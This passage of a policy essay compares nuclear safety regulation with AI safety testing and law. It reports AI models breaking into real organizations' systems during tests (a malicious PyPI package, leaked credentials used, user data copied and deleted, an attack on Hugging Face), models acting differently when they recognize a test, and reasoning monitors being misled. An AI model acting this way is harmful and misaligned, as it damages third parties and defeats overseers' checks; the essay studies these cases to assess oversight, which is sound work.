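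Marcus's finding that autonomy seems to go with better results is hard for the NRC to apply, because the plants that need to improve are the ones it has least reason to trust with autonomy. A badly managed utility might use its freedom to do less. The study supports giving good plants more autonomy, but it is much weaker support for loosening the rules at bad ones.

Stephanie Morrow and Valerie Barnes of the NRC and Kenneth Koves of INPO tested safety culture more directly in *Exploring the Relationship Between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations* (2014). They used an INPO survey of 2,876 people at 63 plant sites, nearly all the sites in the country. They averaged the answers for each site and compared the averages with measures of the site's performance in the same year and the next.

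Sites where staff reported a better safety culture generally did better on several of the measures, but the correlations were modest and varied between measures. With 63 sites, a correlation must be at least about 0.25 in size to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A correlation of 0.3 would be significant but would account for only 9 per cent of the variation between sites, and its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.51. Researchers who compare several parts of a survey with several measures of performance should also expect some chance findings. In 20 independent tests of relationships that do not exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 64 per cent.

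Poor performance could also lower survey scores, since people who have just been through a year with several shutdowns are likely to give gloomier answers about their plant. Comparing the survey with the next year's performance only partly solves this, because bad years tend to follow bad years. If the survey only reflects current performance, with a correlation of 0.4, and performance has a correlation of 0.6 from one year to the next, the survey will still have a correlation of 0.24 with the next year's performance.

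A correlation makes the survey useful to an inspector, who could reasonably look harder at a plant with poor scores, but it does not show that raising the scores would make the plant safer. To test that, researchers would need to change the culture at some plants, chosen at random, and leave others alone for years, which no regulator is likely to try. The study also measured fairly common problems, such as shutdowns and equipment failures, because no American plant had a serious accident during the period.

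Both studies support the claim that complying with regulations is not enough to ensure safety. All the sites in the 2014 survey had valid licences and had to meet broadly the same rules, yet their performance differed, and some of the difference was correlated with how their staff worked.

### The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, were repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel when the nozzle moved. Almost all the steel around it was gone. Some cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through the crack for years and eaten a hole more than six inches deep through the steel of the vessel's lid. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, which was not designed to hold pressure, was holding back water at 150 times atmospheric pressure.

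If the lining had burst, the water would have escaped from the top of the reactor, and the emergency pumps would have had to keep the core covered. The NRC later estimated that the problem had raised the probability of core damage in the year before the shutdown by about 0.006, or one chance in 170.

This happened 23 years after Three Mile Island, at a plant with resident NRC inspectors, regular INPO evaluations and a programme for controlling boric acid corrosion. In its root-cause report of August 2002, the owner, FirstEnergy, blamed a management focus on production and "taking minimum actions to meet regulatory requirements", and concluded that this had led staff to accept degraded equipment. Its explanation closely matches the Commission's claim that attention to compliance can displace attention to safety.

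FirstEnergy had reasons to choose that explanation, because it needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant, and a report about culture, along with new managers and new training, was a good way to show that it had changed. But evidence from before the discovery supports the explanation. The plant's unidentified leakage had risen, but staff took some comfort from its staying well under the limit of one gallon a minute. When filters in the containment kept clogging with rust and boric acid, staff changed them more often. For about ten years the company put off cutting larger openings in the structure above the lid, which would have let people inspect and clean the lid properly.

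Davis-Besse, like Unit 2, was not in compliance. Its licence allowed no leakage through the wall of the reactor vessel or its nozzles. The company had also given the NRC false information about its earlier inspections. It paid a fine of $5.45 million in 2005 and another $28 million in 2006 to settle a criminal case. It is fair to call this a case of rule-breaking, but people were also relying on the appearance of compliance. The staff had not looked closely enough to know that the vessel was leaking, and the leak rate they could see was comfortably within its limit. This supports the narrower version of the displacement claim, which also fits Unit 2 best.

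The NRC had several chances to find the hole. After inspectors discovered dangerous nozzle cracks at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, the agency asked the most vulnerable plants in August 2001 to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made this decision largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. NRC inspectors also had access to a report with a photograph from 2000 showing rust-coloured boric acid running down the reactor's lid, but nobody at the agency followed it up.

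GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC had incomplete and inaccurate information about the plant and considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so NRC inspectors examined the plant less closely than they might have. In 2000 the agency had also replaced its periodic grades with the Reactor Oversight Process, which uses numerical indicators and colour-coded inspection findings. Utilities had complained, with some justification, that the old grades were subjective. But an inspector who thinks that a plant's managers are too willing to tolerate rust can express that in a grade, and may have difficulty fitting it into an indicator.

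Political pressure may have contributed too. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that a Republican Congress in the 1990s moved to cut the NRC's staff by almost half, and that the agency's fines then dropped sharply. The magazine cites three political scientists who found that enforcement had softened considerably. Fines may also have dropped because plants were breaking fewer rules, and plant performance had improved by then. But the agency's reluctance to close Davis-Besse is consistent with the magazine's account.

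INPO's failure is harder to examine because its evaluations are confidential. It may have failed partly because the lid sits inside the containment under insulation and people can inspect it only when the reactor is shut down, while INPO's teams usually visit running plants. INPO promotes reliability as well as safety, and a plant that runs for long periods without interruption looks well managed. Davis-Besse ran well partly because its managers kept putting off work that would have lengthened a shutdown.

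The expert visitors were more likely than a checklist to connect the clogged filters with the rising leakage, but they either missed the connection or failed to get anyone to act on it. Peer reviewers come from the same industry and may share its assumptions. Many engineers thought the lid was hot enough to boil away leaking water and leave dry boric acid, which does little harm to steel. The deposits would not have alarmed a visitor who believed this.

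After 2002, INPO and the NRC both gave safety culture more attention. INPO published principles for a strong safety culture in 2004, and the NRC added safety culture to its oversight process in 2006. It is hard to know how much good this has done. An inspector who finds several problems with a common cause can now formally raise that cause, but a company can learn which traits the NRC looks for and write its reports to match.

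### Reforming the NRC, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, politicians have pressed the NRC to license reactors faster. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act that year with support from both parties (88 to 2 in the Senate), and President Biden signed it in July. The act lowered fees for companies developing advanced reactors. It also required the NRC to look for ways to make its licensing and inspections more efficient, and to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The new mission statement, adopted in January 2025, includes "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

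President Trump went much further in an executive order of 23 May 2025. He wrote that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from remote risks without enough regard for the downsides. The order limited decisions on new reactors to 18 months and decisions on extending the life of existing ones to one year. It called for the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules by November 2026, and to reconsider its radiation limits. The agency was also to cut staff in some areas, reduce the role of its standing committee of outside experts, and make inspections less burdensome. In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson.

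The agency has moved quickly to revise its rules, through its framework for new designs, the broad overhaul it proposed in September 2026, and the changes to operator licensing already described. It also aims to spend fewer inspection hours on matters with little bearing on risk.

Supporters can find much to agree with in the Commission's report. The Commission complained about complicated, voluminous rules and thought the committee of outside experts should not have to review every application. Pigford thought unreasonable rules led companies merely to comply. Dropping a rule that does nothing for safety gives engineers more time to look for real hazards. Delay can also do harm, because a coal or gas plant may keep running if a nuclear plant is never built, and air pollution from fossil fuels kills far more people than American reactors have.

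Opponents have a strong argument about independence, because a mission to enable deployment restores some of the promotional role that Congress took from the regulator when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission. The Kemeny Commission's proposed administrator would also have served at the President's pleasure, so the Commission did not oppose presidential control as such. But it expected that control to make someone answerable for safety, and it wanted the expert committee strengthened.

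The Commission wanted a presumption in favour of a safety improvement unless its cost clearly outweighed its benefit. Since 1988 the NRC has ignored cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, and weighed it only for improvements beyond that. In the executive order, Trump asked the agency to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power as well. This is reasonable in principle, but regulators under pressure to approve reactors could easily give these visible benefits too much weight against a risk that may not materialize for decades.

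Deadlines are harder to judge. The Commission recommended them for settling open safety questions. A deadline for deciding on a licence may also get such questions settled, if the staff can refuse an application that leaves important ones open. If in practice they can't refuse, they will probably grant the licence and put the questions off, as happened with the generic issues at Unit 2.

A shorter rule book could help if inspectors spend the time they save looking at how plants actually run. If the NRC inspects less, it will rely more on INPO, whose influence at Peach Bottom depended on the NRC's power to close the plant. INPO also has less information about the new companies, because a firm building its first reactor has no operating record to evaluate and, if nobody else runs the same design, few peers who know its weak points.

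## What AI safety demonstrations require and what they leave untested

In the European Union and every US state, an AI developer decides whether its model is safe enough to release. It doesn't need a licence for each model, whereas Metropolitan Edison needed one for its reactor. But the EU and a few states now require developers of the most capable models to publish or file some of their reasons for judging a model safe enough. Those reasons can take several forms that look similar in writing.

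### Checklists, safety cases and monitoring

In a checklist demonstration, the developer completes a fixed set of tests or documents, and the developer or a regulator treats this as enough to release the model. For example, a company might release any model that scores below a set mark on a test of biological weapons knowledge. The NRC's emergency cooling rule worked similarly, since an applicant met it by calculating a temperature that stayed under the limit.

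With a checklist, two developers can run the same tests, outsiders can compare the results, and a manager in a hurry can't easily argue away a failed item. But a checklist doesn't require anyone to explain why passing every item would show that a system is safe.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer makes a claim, for example that the model will not help an amateur build a biological weapon, and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support, such as that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge or that its safeguards block nearly all such requests. Critics can then challenge any step. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

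A safety case can also become a checklist. The Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod aircraft, and in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the task as paperwork.

Monitoring means collecting evidence after release, from user reports, logs and outside researchers. It finds rare failures better than testing does, because a model gets far more use than any tester can give it. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). That would mean 3,000 failures a day if people used it a million times daily. But monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened.

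### The European code of practice

The most detailed requirements are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code or by other means. When the code came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expected developers to test and secure their models.

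Under the code, a developer must assess four listed risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The developer must also look for other risks under broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights. It chooses the tests, but they must include open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour. It also sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decides how much risk is acceptable, with a safety margin.

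Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too. A developer can skip this if the model is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed, or if the developer searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, the developer has to treat the missing check as extra uncertainty.

If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead, and may have to hold back, restrict or recall the model. It must send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and a description of the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This comes close to a safety case. Under a similar requirement, Metropolitan Edison could usefully have listed operators turning off the pumps as one of those conditions.

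Other parts of the code are easier to satisfy with paperwork. In Measure 8.3, developers commit to promoting "a healthy risk culture". The European Commission lists possible signs of one, including leaders who explain the safety framework to staff and a yearly notice about whistleblower protection. A company could do both in a couple of emails. A much better sign on the same list is that staff use the internal reporting channels and someone acts appropriately on the reports, which is close to what the Kemeny Commission called closure. METR (2025), a research organization that tests AI models, included a heading for risk culture in its outline of a framework based on the code. A company could easily fill in that section without changing how it treats warnings.

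According to the code's objectives, adhering to the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The staff is small for such strong powers. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*),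 while INPO sends about twenty people to evaluate one nuclear plant.

### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws leave more to the companies. *California SB 53* (2025) applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and uses third parties to assess risk. The developer chooses the tests and thresholds, and the law does not specify how much outside assessment there should be.

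The state defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

California allows a developer to release a model that does badly on a test. The developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, misleads the public about that framework or fails to report a serious incident. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount that the smallest developer subject to all of the law's requirements earns in about 17.5 hours.

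A developer may change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A company whose new model crossed a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, explain why and remain in compliance, though the risk of bad publicity might deter it.

An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a good argument for that approach, defending mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Pigford would probably have agreed, given his complaints about technically unreasonable regulations. But when a company writes its own standard, compliance shows only that the company did what it promised.

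SB 53 is stronger on warnings because it requires large developers to give employees who work on serious risks a way to report dangers anonymously, and to send whoever files a report monthly updates on the company's response. Under such a rule, Bert Dunn could have received about thirteen updates before the accident at Three Mile Island.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duties as California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state, but it covers their ownership and contact details, not the model's safety. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New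 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

| | Who picks the risks and tests | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Four listed risks, plus others the developer finds; the developer picks the tests | The AI Office, and usually outside evaluators | The developer must reduce the risk or withhold the model; the European Commission can restrict it and impose fines |
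| California SB 53 | The state defines catastrophic risk; the developer picks the tests | The Attorney General enforces the law | No ban on release; up to $1 million for each breach of the law |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | A new state office and the Attorney General | No ban on release; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Company frameworks | The developer | Mostly its own staff | More safeguards, a delay or a revised framework |

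From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The auditor must evaluate the company's compliance with the law and its internal controls, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audits will confirm compliance with the companies' own standards. Such an audit might have helped with the neglected quality assurance plan at Unit 2, but not with the operators' training, which met the standard.

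### What companies require of themselves

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Under each framework, staff test new models for a few dangerous capabilities and add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. Outside groups often test the models too, but usually by invitation.

The companies have not agreed on which risks to include. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracked in its Preparedness Framework, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both companies employ experts on these models, so the disagreement suggests that any short list depends partly on judgment.

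A model that reaches a threshold usually gets more safeguards and is then released. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 might give dangerous help with biological weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections. Google DeepMind's framework calls for a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a critical threshold.

Companies can also relax these commitments. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. This flexibility makes some sense, since a careful company that stops alone may leave the field to others. But it also makes the frameworks a less reliable limit on what a company will do.

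Developers publish their test results in documents called system cards or model cards, sometimes after releasing the model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card. SB 53 now requires a developer to publish its report by the time it deploys the model.

### Tests that reached the real internet

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests. It added a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic says all four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The model had to break into a fictional target's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, it had no internet access, but a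 misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 caused Anthropic the most concern. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems, probably all security companies' automatic scanners, installed it. One of them leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped when it concluded they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after failing to find a way to abandon its task, and Anthropic did not discover this until August.

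The prompt's statement about internet access, like the relief valve light at Unit 2, reflected what the designers intended rather than what had happened. The exercise depended on that statement being true, because an attack inside a sealed network harms nobody and the model is only following instructions, while the same attack on an open network may be a crime.

The exercise's score could not reveal the mistake, because a model gets credit for finding the hidden information whether or not the network is sealed. Someone had to check the network separately, which they could have done easily by trying to reach an outside address before each run.

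The models also failed to question what they had been told. In July Anthropic said that Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of the simulation, which made the incidents look mainly like operational failures. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies classified 79 per cent of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

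The researchers then reran parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that the internet might be real, but carried on about as often as before. It gave up its original route for uploading the package only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and pursued its task recklessly.

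It is reasonable not to read too much into these incidents, because the models were carrying out attacks as instructed, without the safeguards that come with released products. Anthropic found that one set of its product safeguards would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, and it believes that none of the four would have happened on a properly sealed network. But the misconfiguration is only part of the explanation. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

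### What passing leaves open

Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no intended solution within its limits and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. It has now added one, but thinks other gaps probably remain.

Some of these gaps come from lists of risks, which, like the NRC's safety-related label, draw attention to some dangers and away from others. Under the state laws, a harm counts as catastrophic only if it is very large and comes from a single incident. The harm from a model that gave slightly dangerous medical advice to millions of people would fall outside the definition, however many it hurt in total. The EU code is broader because developers must look for risks beyond the four it lists, but they have more freedom in how they judge those other risks.

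The list of incidents that developers must report is narrow too. California and New York require reports of catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from certain failures, and cases where a model dangerously deceives its developer. Nobody was hurt in Anthropic's four incidents, and the company found no attempt to hide evidence, so the two states probably would not have required reports of them. The EU code includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers must report within five days of learning that their model was involved.

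A developer could have a complete set of results on a listed risk and still not have tested what mattered. Cyberattacks are on all the lists, and Anthropic was running cybersecurity tests when the incidents happened. Those tests measured how well a model could break into a computer, but were not designed to find out whether it would stop if it discovered that the computer belonged to someone else.

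Testing a model by itself also misses how it interacts with other systems. The malicious package did most of its damage because security scanners installed it automatically, as they normally do, and one of them leaked its login details. The EU code requires developers to take account of the software and tools that people are likely to use with a model, but developers can't reproduce every outside system it might interact with.

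One AI system can also mislead another. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. A developer that tested the model and the monitors separately might have been satisfied with both. Each of the four incidents involved a single copy of Claude, so they provide no evidence about how groups of models behave.

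The people who run tests can make mistakes that no model test will detect. Here, the partner and Anthropic both failed to notice an open connection. Anthropic found the first three incidents only when it reviewed old transcripts. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, as Infosecurity Magazine also reported. The company then searched about 481 million and found no others as serious.

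Careful spot checks would probably have missed the incidents as well. The first three involved six runs among the 141,000 transcripts. Someone reading 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six.

The EU code sets standards for evaluators, such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work, and requires developers to give them enough time and access. It also requires tests to have external validity, meaning the results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Developers can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. But a qualified evaluator could carefully document a network as sealed when it was open.

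The hardest problem for safety testing is that models can behave differently when they recognize a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real cases, but recognizes four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a failure rate of 0.2 per cent, and more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in the wrong figure. The European Commission requires developers to minimize the risk of such deception, but nobody has a dependable way to rule it out.

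In Anthropic's incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as a test. This also makes it hard to know whether newer models are better. In Anthropic's simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. On the real internet, they might have stopped, or they might have wrongly concluded that it was simulated too.

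## Whether passing AI safety tests breeds complacency

Anthropic's tests missed a serious problem, but a gap in the tests is only where the Kemeny Commission's argument starts. The Commission also thought that people had taken compliance as proof of safety and had looked less hard for other dangers as a result. Applied to AI, its argument would run:

1. Safety tests cover only part of what could go wrong with a model.
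2. Developers or regulators take a pass as proof that the model is safe.
3. As a result, they pay too little attention to risks that the tests do not cover.
4. One of those neglected risks causes serious harm.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) comes close to arguing that passing AI safety tests breeds complacency. It compares AI companies with the organizations behind the Three Mile Island accident, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and concludes that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. The title uses the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people come to accept a dangerous practice because nothing has gone wrong yet.

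Three Mile Island is an awkward example for them. In their account, the operators had got used to informal workarounds, so actual practice no longer matched the written procedures. That describes the hot pipe behind the relief valve quite well, but because it involves people not following rules, it can't show that full compliance may end in disaster. The operators' training would have been a better example because it met the NRC's standard.

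Other writers on AI draw different lessons from past accidents. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, used Three Mile Island to warn that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust and stall the technology. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1*, Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2024) take nearly the opposite view from the Commission, blaming failures in several industries partly on executives who never built a culture of compliance. Metropolitan Edison, with its unused quality assurance plan, would fit their account too.

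The 2025 review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes writers who draw on nuclear safety for domestic AI rules as quite optimistic about building on proven frameworks. The NRC's framework also looked proven before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979.

### What companies conclude from their tests

There is good evidence that the tests cover only part of the risk. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines the tests companies use to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Many are multiple-choice, and the reviewers thought the questions in one, WMDP, were closer to a science quiz than to real laboratory work. Models now get nearly full marks on most published tests of this kind and clearly beat human experts, whom they mostly trailed in early 2023.

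A low score on an easy quiz is reassuring, because a model that doesn't know the basics probably can't help much with a weapon. But developers can't infer much from a high score about whether the model could guide an amateur through practical work. As scores have risen, these quizzes have mostly stopped being reassuring, so developers have to rely on harder tests or on safeguards. This is a problem for safety, but it also makes it harder to be complacent about this risk.

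Whether developers take a pass as proof of safety is less clear. For *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, read test reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies cited these tests to claim that their models were safe, but usually didn't explain why the results, which often looked strong, meant that a model was not too dangerous.

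This is some of the better evidence that companies treat a test result as if it needed no explanation. But a published report may leave out much of the reasoning behind a decision. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that developers already withhold some details about weapons risks because criminals or hostile states could use them. A company could have a sound argument and a good reason not to publish it, although outsiders then have to trust the company without seeing the argument.

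Other checks of the reports have found gaps that make safety claims hard to verify, but they too cannot show whether a company's own staff believed those claims too readily. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares several reports with STREAM, a reporting standard with 23 criteria. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria (55 per cent) for one biology test and 8 of 22 (36 per cent) for another. *Audit Cards* (2025) reports that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

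Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) are more confident. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, they say that AI developers treat benchmarks as safety, and they call some audits and documentation "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". Smart works at Google, so the team has some inside knowledge. But their argument rests mainly on past disasters and examples of AI going wrong, which can show that tests are insufficient without showing what developers believed.

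Some evidence suggests that passing AI safety tests doesn't breed complacency. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous, which a company wouldn't do if it assumed that models were safe until a test proved otherwise. The European Commission doesn't treat following its own code as conclusive. Robert Budnitz testified that the NRC took a risk study as an affirmation of its good work. Nobody at an AI regulator seems to have given similar testimony about their agency, though AI regulators are so new that they have had little time to become complacent.

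### Whether other risks get less attention

Incomplete tests support only the insufficiency claim. The displacement claim needs evidence about conduct, and the most specific evidence so far concerns OpenAI.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes how two employees emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. Some months later, during a test of how well they could exploit vulnerable software, OpenAI's models broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

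The emails resemble Bert Dunn's memorandum at Babcock & Wilcox. In both cases, people inside the company saw a danger and couldn't get anyone to deal with it. But the reason OpenAI's executives reportedly gave was the release date, not that the models had passed their tests or that no rule required more monitoring. The episode therefore fits the displacement claim less well than it fits Pigford's view that economic and other forces drive conduct. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

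AI companies other than OpenAI also face schedule pressure. In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026).

Earlier testimony suggests that complacency can also come from a good record, like Representative Udall's 400 reactor-years without a death. Barkett and colleagues cite public statements by safety researchers who left AI companies between 2024 and 2026, several of whom described standards slipping as one release after another went by without visible harm. This kind of complacency could develop even at a company that ran no safety tests.

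A company could also show its priorities by moving people or money. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if the report was right, it would support the displacement claim only if OpenAI disbanded the team because good test results had made it seem unnecessary, and nobody has produced evidence of that.

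In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had fired staff involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about why they were fired, and OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. The dispute may eventually show how the company treats people who bring bad news, but so far it is weak evidence for any conclusion.

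OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models and announced that it would not release one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026). These decisions were presumably expensive and are hard to reconcile with complacency. But OpenAI made them after the damage was done, and the NRC also moved fast after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979.

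The Hugging Face attack is also not a clear case of harm from a risk that people neglected because models had passed tests. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, called the breach serious but said its immediate consequences were limited. More importantly, OpenAI was still testing the models, so nobody had yet relied on a passing result.

A different version of the displacement claim might fit. If staff think of release as the dangerous moment and testing as the precaution, they may guard the tests less carefully than the product. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses how far the company's safeguards covered internal evaluations, and Anthropic's models were also running without the usual product safeguards when they broke into outside systems. But it is an inference that a focus on release caused these gaps, and a shortage of time would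 explain them just as well.

Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence is consistent with drift but doesn't prove it, since a company that is learning under difficult conditions may look much the same. They suggest examining how companies revise their safety frameworks. Revisions should follow new safety information if a company is learning, and competitors' moves if its standards are drifting. This requires detecting unannounced edits, which *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure.

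This would test for competitive pressure well, but a better test for displacement would compare how much time staff spend on untested risks before and after a test becomes compulsory. The EU's rules offer a chance to make this comparison, because the code names four risks and leaves developers to find the others. If hours spent on the others fell after enforcement began in August 2026 while total safety work stayed level, that would be evidence that listed risks crowd out unlisted ones. But companies would have to disclose how their staff spend their time, which they have little reason to do.

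### How AI differs from reactors

The NRC had a vast body of binding rules in 1979, while California's law prescribes no tests. The Commission's complaint about voluminous regulation therefore hardly applies to AI. A few more requirements are unlikely to overwhelm companies of this size, and it would be a mistake to oppose them on the ground that the NRC had too many.

Companies can comply superficially even without extensive regulation, however. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports an argument by Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, that pausing development is so expensive that companies have strong incentives to comply only superficially with their own commitments. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such commitments. A company that has spent heavily on training a model is in much the same position as a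 utility that applies for an operating licence after building its plant.

Reactors also had an agreed design basis, the set of accidents a plant had to withstand. It omitted important things, but engineers broadly knew what was in it, so a licence had a fairly definite meaning. AI has no such agreed list, so its tests are more likely to miss something. A pass is also harder to treat as proof of safety, because experts don't agree on what a model would have to pass.

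Models change much faster than reactors. Unit 2 received its operating licence more than eight years after its construction permit, and was then supposed to run for decades. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments of AI are mostly one-off, and that companies often update their systems without giving evaluators access to reassess them. An audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A pass is therefore worth less than it was for a reactor, but people have less time to grow comfortable with it. Each new model also gives a developer a chance to improve the tests.

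Unlike a relief valve, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Models are more like reactor operators, who could study for the examination and, in two cases at Unit 1, cheated on it. This is a strong reason to think that passing safety tests is not enough, but a weaker reason to expect complacency, because developers know about the problem and publish research on it.

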